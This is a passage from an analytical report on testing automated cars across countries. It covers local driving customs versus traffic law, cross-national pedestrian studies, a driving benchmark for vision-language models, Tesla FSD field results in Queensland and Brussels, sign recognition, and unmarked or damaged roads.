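Suppose the law in two countries gives priority to the driver coming from the right. (The countries and figures in this example are invented.) In each country, an automated car on a quiet street approaches a crossroads with a busy street, where there are no lights or priority signs. A human driver is approaching on the busy street from the car's left, so the automated car has priority.

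| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The driver from the right goes first | The same |
| Practice | Nearly everyone follows the rule | Drivers on the busy street go first |
| What the human driver expects | The automated car will go | The automated car will wait |
| Safe behaviour for the automated car | Go, while watching the other driver | Wait |

Suppose an automated car and a human-driven car are both travelling at 30 km/h and are 20 m from the point where their paths cross, so they would both reach it in 2.4 seconds. In country A, the human driver is already slowing down, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² is enough to stop 2.6 m before that point. In country B, the driver expects the automated car to wait and notices only after 1.2 seconds that it is still coming. After a reaction time of one second, less than 2 m remains for braking. Even braking at 7 m/s², the driver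 reaches the crossing point at about 24 km/h and hits the automated car.

Waiting in country A is less dangerous, but it can still cause a crash. The human driver stops too, and a driver behind the automated car who expects it to go may run into it.

People usually learn what to expect on the road by watching others, so locals' expectations tend to match local practice. Visitors bring their expectations with them. *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 565 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube* (Alam, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Americans driving in Europe who at first took more risks at uncontrolled junctions, probably because they were used to American rules. An automated driving system developed in one country and used in another would be in much the same position, but it might not adapt after a few near misses as a human driver can.

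### Do recordings capture custom?

Besides norms, Scholtes and colleagues exclude road users' expected behavior from the six-layer model to keep the description unbiased and independent of any particular actor. They also avoid the word "interactions", which earlier versions used in layer 4, because it might suggest more than physical movement. This is a sensible choice for a shared description, since engineers can agree much more easily on where a car was than on what its driver intended.

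Layer 4 arguably still includes custom, because it contains trajectories and manoeuvres. If drivers on the quiet street in country B always wait, recordings of the junction will show them waiting. A tester who builds scenarios from those recordings captures the local practice without writing down any norm.

If traffic in country B has been recorded, testers can use the recordings to learn what drivers there do, but the recordings are less useful for learning what drivers expect of each other. They contain hardly any cars that went first against the custom, so a tester cannot learn from them how late the other driver would brake. Replaying a recorded track in a simulator does not help either, because the replayed driver follows the same path whatever the automated car does. To test this dangerous case, the tester needs a simulated driver who reacts, and has to decide what that driver expects.

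Most recordings also come from a few regions. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) lists 30 driving datasets, 20 of which come entirely from Europe or North America. The list names no specific place in Africa or Latin America, although a few broad collections, such as Mapillary Vistas, which has still images from six continents, must cover places there.

Their own dataset fills much of this gap. It identifies 36,204 hours of ordinary city driving in dashcam videos on YouTube, from 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories. They left out crashes and other incidents because these are heavily overrepresented in the clips people share online. This makes the footage a better guide to how people usually drive, but it also removes many of the moments when one road user broke a custom and another braked too late.

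The footage is worldwide, but Alam and colleagues supply automatic detections only for the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Those classes include zebras and giraffes but no auto-rickshaws, handcarts or minibus taxis. A researcher studying how minibus taxis behave in Lagos would have to search the videos for them.

### Pedestrians in different countries

Pedestrians are easier to compare across countries than drivers, because researchers can put everyone on the same virtual street. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger et al., 2024) analysed 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and crossed a two-lane street 60 times. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. In half of the trials, virtual pedestrians also crossed, and their leader chose either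 a risky gap of 4 seconds or a safe one of 6.5 seconds.

| Measure | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Median accepted gap, crossing alone | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Middle half of accepted gaps, crossing alone | 4.5–7.5 s | 5.5–7.5 s |
| Median accepted gap with a risky leader | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Median waiting time | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Median walking speed | 1.43 m/s | 1.48 m/s |

Zhang and colleagues describe the participants in Japan as more cautious, and the waiting times support this. But among people who had waited equally long or let the same number of gaps pass, the average accepted gap differed between the two countries by only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The middle half of the accepted gaps in Germany spans 3 seconds, though some of that spread comes from the random gaps on offer. Even the best models, each trained and tested within one country, were wrong by more than a second on average.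 Knowing where someone comes from therefore helps very little in predicting which gap they will take.

The short gaps matter more to a tester than the median. A quarter of the solo crossings in Saarbrücken used a gap of 4.5 seconds or less. The middle half of the Tokyo data would be the wrong range for German tests, because it starts at 5.5 seconds and would leave out at least a quarter of the German crossings, including all the riskiest ones.

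In the experiment, cars slowed down only at the zebra crossing, so the results show how people choose gaps but not whether they expect a driver to make room for them. The experiment also covered only one city in each country. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings* (2018), a field comparison, is similarly limited to three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, and reports no significant difference in crossing speed between them.

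Dashcam videos cover many more countries, but the measurements are much rougher. *Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) used 1,609 hours of video from 650 cities in 133 countries. Software counted a crossing when a person moved from one side of the picture to the other, and converted pixels into metres using the average height of people in that country. It also measured how long people stood nearly still before setting off, which the researchers call decision time.

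The average crossing speed was 0.81 m/s, and national averages ranged from 0.41 in Angola to 1.14 in San Marino. These speeds are probably too low. Alam and colleagues discarded every speed above 1.42 m/s to exclude people on skateboards and bicycles. Both medians in the table above are higher than that, so the same rule would have discarded more than half of the virtual-reality data. Their average for Brazil is 0.76 m/s, almost the same as the 0.75 that an earlier study found for 1,911 people in São Paulo with an average age of 70. Another study they cite measured averages of 1.31 and 1.39 m/s at crossings in Kuala Lumpur.

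The decision times in the two studies are inconsistent. The country study gives an average of 3.31 seconds. Alam and colleagues, using much the same method in 565 cities, give a daytime average of 0.31 seconds, although their software counts a pause only if it lasts at least one second. One study gives 1.05 seconds for Sofia and the other gives 10.50 for Bulgaria, so there may be a misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units. Until this is resolved, testers should not use absolute values from either study.

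Comparisons within the country study may still be informative, especially between Belgium and India, where decision times were 3.27 and 3.26 seconds. Alam and colleagues suggest that pedestrians in Belgium start quickly because crossings clearly give them priority, while pedestrians in India look for a gap and may speed up or stop halfway to let a vehicle pass. They base this explanation on other research and did not measure it in the videos. If they are right, a simulated pedestrian who waits 3.3 seconds and then walks steadily across could be realistic for Belgium but misleading for India.

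The study's national averages may also be misleading. In Mexico, decision times by day and by night differed by 13.9 seconds, more than the 9.4 seconds between the highest and lowest national averages. This probably has more to do with the small number of night-time pedestrians than with Mexican habits, but someone with only the daytime or only the night-time videos could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about Mexicans.

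Behaviour can also differ within a country. In Kuala Lumpur, people under 20 crossed fastest and people over 55 slowest. Tennant and colleagues note that urban and rural drivers may follow different norms, and that some customs belong to a single city, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light goes green. A test taxonomy should therefore use dimensions such as accepted gap and willingness to give way, with values measured where the system will drive, rather than entries such as "Japanese pedestrian" or "Indian driver". Zhang and colleagues predicted gaps and walking paths better by having software group similar crossings than by relying on the country alone.

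### Local rules as exam questions

Tennant and colleagues report that 88 percent of 8,971 drivers surveyed in 15 countries agreed that there are unwritten rules on the road. But a tester can't learn from this what the rules are, and drivers who agree that they exist may disagree about what they require.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) aims to test vision-language models on local differences in driving. These models take in pictures and text and could form part of a driving system. The paper's handbook gives a rule and the action expected of the car for each of 13 kinds of traffic situation in China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. The test has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real street scenes. The questions don't name the country, so the model has to infer it from clues such as signs and number plates.

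To check that a question depended on the country, they kept the scene fixed and substituted other countries' rules. This check and basic quality filtering reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800. A tester could apply the same check to scenarios and leave out a local rule or custom if changing it never changes the right action.

The models' scores varied widely between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97 percent on perception questions about American scenes and 16 percent on Japanese ones. Its Japanese score rose to 82 percent when it was given the relevant rule, so it had apparently detected the signs but couldn't interpret them. But a wrong rule lowered the models' scores, because they tended to apply it without checking it against the scene. A manufacturer that loads a national rulebook into the car would need to be sure it's the right one.

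Some of the correct answers came from choosing the cautious option rather than from local knowledge. InternVL3-8B scored 61 percent with the pictures and 49 percent without them. Ma and colleagues explain that slowing down or yielding is often a plausible answer whatever the scene. All the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and stronger ones may answer questions about the rules more accurately.

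The benchmark also does not separate traffic law from driving practice. A situation could qualify because of differences in law, in enforcement and compliance, or in road equipment, but the handbook gives only one expected action per country. If drivers in a country rarely stop at pedestrian crossings although the law requires it, the handbook can list either stopping or not stopping as correct, but not both.

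The leading example, from Ma and colleagues, compares turns that aren't equivalent. It contrasts countries that generally forbid turning right on red, such as Japan and Britain, with the United States and China, which often allow it. But people in Japan and Britain drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses the oncoming traffic. The fair comparison would be with a left turn in those countries.

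### Informal use as a set of test dimensions

Taxonomies tend to follow the official use that road designers give each part of the street, so buses stop at bus stops and pedestrians walk on the pavement or cross the road. In many cities, people also use the street in ways designers did not plan. Tennant and colleagues summarise a 1985 study of traffic in Egypt, where drivers made unexpected turns, went through red lights late at night, drove on pavements and asked other drivers for space. They call the example dated, and it should not be read as a description of Cairo today, but it is still a useful list of behaviours to look for.

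A tester can break such uses down into dimensions like any others. These are some possibilities:

| Informal use | What a tester could vary |
|---|---|
| Minibus taxis that stop on demand | Distance from a marked stop, braking rate, whether the driver pulls over, whether someone at the kerb is signalling |
| Street vendors on the road | Distance from the kerb, direction of walking, time taken to move away when the queue starts |
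| Driving against the traffic | Type of vehicle, speed, distance at which it becomes visible, side on which it passes |
| Horn and headlight signals | Position of the sender, length and number of signals, local meanings and how common each one is |

Only some driving customs need a new category. A minibus taxi can be classed as a "bus" or "van", but a simulated one that stops only at marked stops lacks the property that matters, which is stopping when hailed. Random stops would be a poor substitute, because a local driver who sees someone at the kerb raise a hand expects the minibus ahead to brake. If the simulated minibus stops without such a signal, the test measures how fast the automated car brakes but not whether it can anticipate the stop. The six-layer model, as described by Scholtes and colleagues, allows relations between entities, such as "drives behind", so a tester could add "hails".

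A vehicle driving against the traffic leaves other drivers less time to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a motorcycle travelling at 30 km/h becomes visible 60 m ahead. If both are travelling the same way, the car catches up in 10.8 seconds. If the motorcycle is oncoming, they meet in 2.7 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car stops after 2.5 seconds, when the motorcycle is still about 18 m away.

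When an automated car has stopped for a motorcycle coming the wrong way but the motorcycle is still moving, the outcome depends on where the rider expects to pass. If wrong-way riders keep close to the kerb, the car should leave them room there. A system that pulls over to the kerb in uncertain situations, which would be reasonable on most roads, would move into the rider's path. Tests that vary only speed and distance would not reveal this problem.

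Signals are harder, because the same headlight flash can have opposite meanings. Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver flashes from 40 m away while travelling at 50 km/h. If the flash means "go ahead", the automated car can turn. If it means "I'm coming", the oncoming car arrives in 2.9 seconds, and a turn that takes 4 seconds ends in a crash unless somebody brakes. Waiting by mistake causes a delay of only a few seconds, so a sensible system would wait until the oncoming car is clearly slowing, whatever the flash means locally. These delays could add up in a city where drivers settle most turns by flashing and slow down only once the turning car starts to move.

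To weight these dimensions, testers need local counts, such as how often minibuses stop away from marked stops. Worldwide dashcam footage could supply some of these counts once someone labels it, though a forward-facing camera would miss a vendor approaching from the side.

### Law or custom as the pass criterion

Test scenarios that include local driving behaviour still need a standard for the automated car to meet, and experts disagree about what it should be. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted automated vehicles to adapt to local conventions, such as who customarily yields. Another thought they should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, for example at roundabouts. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes both formal and informal rules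 in its definition of socially compliant driving, but the definition does not rank them.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because some customs only ask a driver to give up a right. At the crossroads in country B, the automated car may legally go first, but the law does not forbid it to wait. The difficult cases are those in which custom asks the driver to break a rule:

| Situation | Passes under the law | Passes under local practice |
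|---|---|---|
| Crossroads in country B | Going first or waiting | Waiting |
| Speed limit of 50 km/h, most traffic at 65 | 50 km/h or less | About 65 km/h |
| Red light at night that most drivers ignore | Stopping | Slowing down, then going |

Anyone can read traffic law, but it is less definite than a tester might hope. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that legislators write traffic laws for people to interpret, and that social norms or judges often settle the exceptions. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a British driver making way for an ambulance, whom other people expect to bend a rule if necessary, although the Highway Code advises against mounting the kerb. If a test requires a system never to break a rule, a system that passes might block the ambulance.

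A legal criterion also has to be local. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that duties depend on the scenario and can differ even between cities in one country, because posted limits differ. It proposes software that derives the driving requirements for a traffic scenario from the applicable laws. This could save testers a lot of work, but it would give countries A and B the same requirements at the crossroads.

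A more serious drawback of using practice as the criterion is that common behaviour can be dangerous or unfair. If most drivers speed, a system that speeds would pass. Tennant and colleagues also cite research finding that drivers of expensive cars in some places are less likely to give way to pedestrians, and that drivers yield less often to people from some racial groups. A system trained to match typical local driving could copy this bias and pass because of it.

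A workable compromise is to have the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave as local people do and expect what local people expect. The automated car must still obey the law, with whatever exceptions the courts allow, and avoid a crash. At the crossroads in country B, the car would then fail if it went first and pass if it waited. At the red light, it would have to stop with a driver close behind who expects it to go, so it might need to brake earlier and more gently than elsewhere.

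This only works if the tester doesn't assume that other road users obey the law. Many prediction models are built on that assumption, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications*, although some researchers have trained networks to recognise when a road user is about to break a rule. If the car's prediction model and the simulated traffic are both built on the assumption that drivers give way to the right, the car will pass every simulated run at the crossroads but crash on the road in country B.

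On some roads, no lawful behaviour may be safe enough. If an automated vehicle keeps to a 50 km/h limit in traffic doing 65, other vehicles will constantly overtake it, and its own careful driving cannot entirely prevent another driver from misjudging the manoeuvre. The test can measure how often that happens, but a regulator has to decide whether to enforce the limit, raise it, keep automated vehicles off that road or accept the risk.

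Companies may try to make such decisions themselves. An engineer at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that if its new rules were good, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?" Mobileye, which makes driving systems, has a mathematical model of safe driving that its developers say they can adjust to local laws and practices. Tennant and colleagues think it allows little adjustment. They worry that writing road rules into code will make them rigid and uniform everywhere, when people now interpret them flexibly. They draw mainly on existing literature and the history of road rules, especially Britain's Highway Code, so their argument doesn't show how engineers or regulators elsewhere would make the choice.

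## Roads, signs and markings

An automated car has to work out what local law requires, mostly from signs, traffic lights and painted lines. These differ between countries, and on many roads they have worn away or never existed.

### A hundred days in Queensland

In 2026 a team at the University of Queensland used a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) every day for more than 100 days on the state's roads. The system can drive a whole route, but it counts as driver assistance because a person has to watch it constantly. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports more than 500 safety-critical events, or about five a day. The team never completed a trip without intervening.

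An event qualified if the driver had to intervene or if it revealed an important limitation, so not all of the 500 events were near misses. Some interventions were probably mild, such as pressing the accelerator when the car was holding up traffic. Zheng gives no distance, so a rate per kilometre cannot be calculated.

Several problems kept coming back:

- The driver had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time at limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those in school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school limit in the evening.
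- Near a railway crossing, the car ahead stopped, and Zheng braked hard because FSD could have ended up standing on the tracks.
- At a point where two lanes merged, neither FSD nor the other car slowed down.
- FSD often struggled at complex roundabouts and misread steep or poorly marked streets full of parked cars.
- It mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians.
- On a small bridge near Zheng's home, it weaved from side to side almost every time.

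Zheng also found that the car often drove with a precision that people would struggle to match. The team's public archive, White Box Autonomy's *First-hand Reports*, lists 64 events up to April 2026 and rates 27 of them simply as "impressive", including a smooth trip around an exceptionally complicated roundabout. White Box Autonomy collects both good and bad drives and has a special interest in rare events. It gives no sampling method, so the archive can show that something happened but not how often.

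### Which of these problems are Australian?

Tesla's full test list is not public, so nobody outside the company can say which gaps it has. It is still possible to ask what kind of gap would let each problem through:

| Problem | Gap that would hide it | Regional? |
|---|---|---|
| School-zone limits | Missing property: the hours and days when the limit applies | Partly |
| Merging lanes | Missing property: which vehicle is ahead | Partly |
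| Complex roundabouts | Wrong range or frequency | Partly |
| E-scooter riders | Missing category | No |
| The small bridge | None of the four | No |
| Railway crossings | None of the four | No |
| Wrong lanes, missed stop lines, drifting towards oncoming traffic | None of the four | No |

Timed school zones also exist in the United States, so only the sign design and school calendar are local. Merging has a clearer local element, because Australian rules give priority to whichever vehicle is ahead when two lines of traffic become one without a lane marking. A simulated merge that leaves out which vehicle is ahead, or how the other driver interprets that, would miss the conflict that Zheng had to break up. Australia also has many roundabouts, and a test programme weighted to American roads would include few.

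Australian e-scooter riders confused this car, but e-scooters are common in cities on several continents, so the problem is not specific to Australia. E-scooters may well be missing from older lists.

The archive describes the bridge as narrow, with a refuge in the middle where pedestrians can wait. On one drive FSD drifted towards oncoming traffic there. On another it got stuck at the left turn onto the bridge, and on the way back it almost drove into oncoming traffic. A test list could include narrow bridges, refuges and turns and still not cover this bridge, because no test combined all three.

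The United States also has places like this. Several red-light incidents involving FSD happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation of FSD in about 2.9 million vehicles. The investigation began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The reports describe cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. These closely resemble entries in the Queensland archive, in which FSD moved into a right-turn-only lane before a left turn and cut into the oncoming lane while turning right.

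Railway crossings are a problem outside Australia too. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six American drivers told NBC News that FSD had failed at crossings, and that NBC News found seven more videos of such failures online. NHTSA then included violations at railway crossings in its request to Tesla for information.

No entry in the archive clearly shows a failed frame of reference. The most likely place for one was a narrow, steep street without lane markings, but FSD passed an oncoming vehicle smoothly there.

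Australian roads may still have made some of these errors more frequent. The study cannot show that Australia caused them, because nobody drove the same car and software on comparable routes in another country with the same threshold for intervening. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reported that testers in the United States had to intervene more than 75 times in about 1,000 miles, or roughly once every 21 km, but with much older software. FSD also passed all ten sampled cases on an American test track, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), but reacting to a dummy car or a dummy child at about 32 km/h is a very different task from driving in ordinary traffic for 100 days.

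Tesla's own figures for Australia and New Zealand look much better than Zheng's. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives one collision per 1.78 million km with FSD and one per 1.07 million km for people driving Teslas themselves. The two sets of figures are compatible because Tesla's FSD figure counts only collisions that neither the software nor the supervising driver prevented, so it excludes the incident at the railway crossing, where Zheng braked. Drivers also choose where to use FSD and may choose easier roads.

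### Getting from a sign to a speed

Software that follows speed limits has to do roughly five things:

1. Find something in the camera image that looks like a sign.
2. Match it to an entry in a catalogue of known signs.
3. Read any number or words on it.
4. Decide whether it applies to this lane, this vehicle and this time of day, and for how far.
5. Compare the result with a stored map and choose a speed.

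FSD uses an end-to-end network that learns to turn camera images into steering and braking, so it may not perform these steps separately, but it still has to get all of them right.

Differences in design affect the first three steps. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals puts speed limits inside a red ring. Most countries that follow it put warnings in a triangle with a red border, though the treaty also allows a yellow diamond. American warning signs are yellow diamonds, and American speed limit signs are white rectangles with the words "SPEED LIMIT" and a number in miles per hour. Australia combines the two styles, with red rings for speed limits and yellow diamonds for most warnings. *Inconsistent Australian road signs making recognition technology 'unreliable'* (2024) describes this mix and quotes a complaint that local councils make their own signs.

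Software can choose only from the catalogue it has. It will probably ignore a council's home-made sign or match it to the nearest official one. (The German catalogue in the six-layer model limits a human tester in much the same way.)

Line colours also vary between countries. A yellow line down the middle of an American road separates opposing directions, while Australian centre lines are normally white and yellow lines at the edge restrict stopping. The Queensland archive includes a lane departure on a road with a dashed yellow edge line, but it also includes lane departures with no yellow line mentioned, so the colour may not have been the cause.

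Traffic light positions also vary by region. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, concludes in *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* that vision systems will probably need training for the positions its members use, because these differ from those used in Europe and Asia.

### When a sign applies

The fourth step caused trouble in Brussels in July 2026, when a Belgian safety group drove a Tesla with FSD for three days. According to johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on 55 percent of the 30 km/h segments tested. In many cases it recognised the 30 km/h sign and then displayed a limit of 50. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) gives the count as 16 of 29 segments. The car's top speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h, and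 its screen displayed too high a limit on about 90 percent of all the segments. The testers had set its speed offset to zero, so they had not set it to exceed the limit.

The car could evidently read the sign, but it may have applied the limit only near the sign and then fallen back on a stored or default value. A zone limit lasts until another sign ends it. If this unconfirmed explanation is right, more pictures of Belgian signs would not help, because the error concerns how far the limit extends.

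Tesla's route tests in Europe might not expose such an error. Tesla's *Article 39* reports over 230,000 tests in six cities, with no safety-critical event and a pass rate above 99 percent. Each test covers a single predefined element, such as a traffic light, a roundabout or a crosswalk. A zone limit applies to an area, so a tester who checks elements one by one could miss it.

Before allowing FSD, the Belgian authorities looked for differences between Belgian and Dutch roads and rules, with about 5,000 km of driving planned, as Landauro (2026) reported for Reuters. The targets included trams, cycle streets, supplementary signs and the detection of built-up areas, according to EVwire. Drivers may not overtake cyclists in a Belgian cycle street. Flanders approved the system in June, but a month later the safety group's car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in these streets. It did not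 display the correct speed limit in any of the six it visited, according to Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*.

The official test may have missed the problem, the software may have changed afterwards, or the authorities may have seen the problem and accepted it. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) quotes a Flemish spokesperson who says the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must correct any error. Under that standard, a tester can record a failure in a cycle street and still pass the car. An automated driving system with nobody ready to take over could not pass this way.

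The Belgian sample is small, with one car and roads that the group chose for their low speed limits. The group also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, so the car seems to have handled them better than it handled traffic rules.

In school zones, the fourth step also depends on the time. If a limit of 40 km/h applies for four hours a day on 200 school days a year, it is active for 800 of 8,760 hours, or about 9 percent. Software that always ignores the sign is then right 91 percent of the time and software that always obeys it only 9 percent, although ignoring it is far more dangerous. The archive has an example of each error. In one, FSD detected an active school zone but kept accelerating. In the other, it stayed at 40 km/h on a road where the limit had gone back up to 70, and drivers behind became impatient.

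A tester who samples times at random would see mostly inactive school zones. It makes more sense to choose specific times: a minute before the limit starts, a minute after it starts, a Saturday, and a weekday in the school holidays. The holiday test requires a calendar for the right state, because Australian states set their own school holidays.

### Electronic signs

Road operators use electronic signs to change the speed limit when traffic or weather changes. The LEDs in many of these signs flash on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera can photograph the sign while they are dark.

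In a hypothetical example, the LEDs flash 100 times a second and are lit for a quarter of each 10-millisecond cycle, leaving 7.5 milliseconds dark. A camera that collects light for 4 milliseconds per image will miss the LEDs' light entirely if it starts in the first 3.5 milliseconds of the dark part, which happens in 35 percent of its images. At 200 flashes a second, the dark part lasts only 3.75 milliseconds, so every image catches some light. Austroads reports broad industry support for a minimum of 200 Hz, at least on signs that drivers must obey.

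In a simulation, an electronic sign usually looks like a printed one unless someone models its flashing. The taxonomy has a category for the sign but omits its refresh rate, a missing property like the height of a kangaroo's feet.

Older field results suggest that the problem was serious. iMOVE Australia (2020), a transport research centre, summarises a trial in which seven commercial vehicles covered 5,500 km of motorway in south-east Queensland. The vehicles misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65 percent of the time on open roads and 95 percent of the time in tunnels. In another project it describes, a system that used only a camera detected about 40 percent of several kinds of sign, including speed limit, give-way and pedestrian crossing signs. Training on local data improved detection, but not enough for a car to drive itself safely.

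The motorway trial dates from 2019, and software has improved a lot since. According to zecar, Tesla says version 14 of FSD, which reached Australia in mid-2026, recognises signs better. But the car in Brussels was also running version 14. A system can get much better at finding and reading signs and still be poor at deciding when they apply.

### Gravel, potholes and roads without edges

Many roads have no signs or markings. The British specification PAS 1883 covers most of the conditions found on such roads. It classes gravel as a loose surface, lists potholes among surface features with cracks, ruts and swells, and allows the edge of a drivable area to be "none". A checklist based on the specification would therefore show no missing category. However, testers choose the values for each category, and no manufacturer seems to have published the pothole depths or gravel types it tested.

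At 80 km/h, with a half-second reaction time, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt stops in about 46 m. If loose gravel allows only 4 m/s², the car needs about 73 m. A tester who based the braking range on wet and dry asphalt might set the lower limit at 5 m/s², which would make the range too narrow to include gravel.

Test taxonomies need to cover more than the size of potholes. After rain, a deep pothole can look like a puddle. Drivers who know the road also swerve around potholes, so an automated car behind them has to allow for sideways movement with no visible cause. A taxonomy that lists potholes as a surface feature and swerving as a separate behaviour would need to link the two.

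For *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (2021), Rithish, Modhugu and colleagues recorded 75 hours of video over 2,000 km of road across one Indian city. Their software found no lane markings on 60.3 percent of the roads, potholes on 4.0 percent of stretches and defects in 37.5 percent of traffic signs.

The pothole figure is probably too low. In tests on labelled images, 66 percent of the software's pothole detections were correct, and it found 53 percent of the real potholes. For every 100 potholes it reported, the images contained about 125. If the error rates were the same across the city, the true share would be nearer 5 percent than 4, although the team also filtered out brief detections, which changes the balance a little. The software misidentified early-afternoon shadows as potholes and missed real ones hidden by dense traffic.

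The detector also scored lower for potholes on more damaged roads, with 56 out of 100 where damage was light, 32 where it was moderate and 36 where it was heavy. A manufacturer that tests its pothole detector only on good roads would therefore overestimate how well it works on damaged ones. The detector dates from 2020 and a current one should do better, but many roads would still lack lane markings. If 60 percent of a city's roads have no markings, a test programme in which nearly every road has them barely covers the most common case.

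Changing the weights will not be enough for roads that have no definite edge. Many of the usual terms, such as distance from the edge or position in the lane, depend on an observer being able to tell where the road stops. On a gravel track that fades into dirt, two observers might place the edge a metre apart, which makes those terms unreliable. The Indian Driving Dataset's label for drivable roadside ground partly describes such a track. A tester could also record how firm the ground is at each distance from the wheel tracks, and how far local drivers move over for oncoming vehicles.

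An automated car can misjudge the edge of even a well-built road. On a freeway ramp in Queensland, FSD seems to have mistaken the shoulder for an extra lane, and drove fast with half the car on it. On another road, it kept to the 50 km/h limit over a surface so rough that Zheng's daughter became frightened. A test that checked only whether the car obeyed the speed limit would pass the second drive.

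### Changing the car or changing the road

Manufacturers can adapt the car to each country, or road agencies can make roads easier for machines. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that companies must adapt every launch to local markings, signs, rules and driving culture. CarExpert reports that Tesla tuned its model for Australia and New Zealand before selling FSD there. newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland object that Tesla's training data are weighted heavily towards California, and that Finnish officials questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h.

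Zheng wants both sides to make changes. The article proposes clearer lane markings, consistent signs, better surfaces and simpler junctions. Agencies could make many of these improvements during ordinary maintenance or while Brisbane prepares for the 2032 Olympics. Queensland's transport department sponsors Zheng's chair, although it would also have to pay for some of the improvements.

Zheng's proposals include repeating speed signs more often. If software detects 40 percent of signs and its misses are independent, it detects at least one of two signs 64 percent of the time and at least one of three 78 percent. Repetition therefore helps when a truck blocks the view of a sign. If the software misses a sign because it was not trained on its design, it will miss every copy. In Brussels, where the car read the limit and then stopped applying it, repetition might correct the speed briefly after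 each sign.

Agencies could also replace a printed school-zone sign with an electronic one that lights up only when the limit applies. The car would then not need a clock or calendar, but it would have to read an LED sign. Standards Australia has a standard for electronic speed limit signs, AS 5156:2020. Austroads' *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs* proposes criteria that agencies could write into their specifications.

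A digital map of speed limits could help where signs are hard to read or far apart. Peiris, Newstead and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist*, study the safety benefits that three Australian states lose because cars that read speed signs pass too few of them. But stored maps were sometimes wrong in the 2019 motorway trial. In *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles*, Austroads expects most manufacturers to keep treating the physical sign as the authority, because it is what the law recognises, and to use databases as a supplement.

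Manufacturers that adapt their cars pass the cost on to customers, who already pay $149 a month for FSD in Australia. Taxpayers and local councils pay if agencies adapt the roads instead. Some of those taxpayers will never own such a car, but fresh paint and legible signs also help human drivers. Zheng does not estimate the cost.

The fairest division of responsibility probably depends on the fault. A council that makes its own speed signs should replace them with standard ones, whether a person or an automated system is driving. There seems to be less reason for Brussels to redesign its 30 km/h zones for a car that reads the signs correctly but then displays 50. Tesla can also fix some local faults without roadworks. For example, NHTSA understands that the company has dealt with the problem at the junction in Joppa.

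Cars could make road repairs cheaper to plan. Zheng suggests that automated vehicles report potholes and faded markings as they drive, and the Indian survey did much the same with a car-mounted camera. But a city that learns that 60 percent of its roads have no lane markings still has to find the money to paint them and to repaint them when they wear off. Until it does, a manufacturer has to build a car that can drive without markings or exclude most of the city's roads from the car's ODD.

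## What a clean test result says about another country

A manufacturer that enters a new country usually arrives with a good test record from home. A short argument holds that this record is weak evidence about the new roads:

1. Testers took the dimensions they vary from the roads of a few countries.
2. Other countries have hazards that vary along other dimensions.
3. A search cannot find failures along dimensions it does not have.
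4. So a search that finds no failures is weak evidence about those other countries.

The conclusion holds up fairly well, but the steps towards it need qualifying, and "weak" needs a number.

### How different are other countries?

The German motorway layouts, American crash codes and European motorcycle registrations leave little doubt about where many dimensions came from. If hazards everywhere varied along the same dimensions, a British list would work well in Bangkok, so a list's origin is a problem only if other countries have hazards that the list misses.

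Some dangers in a new country clearly lie outside the list, such as a kangaroo whose feet leave the ground, or a motorcycle that blocks part of a car's path without crossing a lane line. These two examples don't show how much of the danger the list leaves out.

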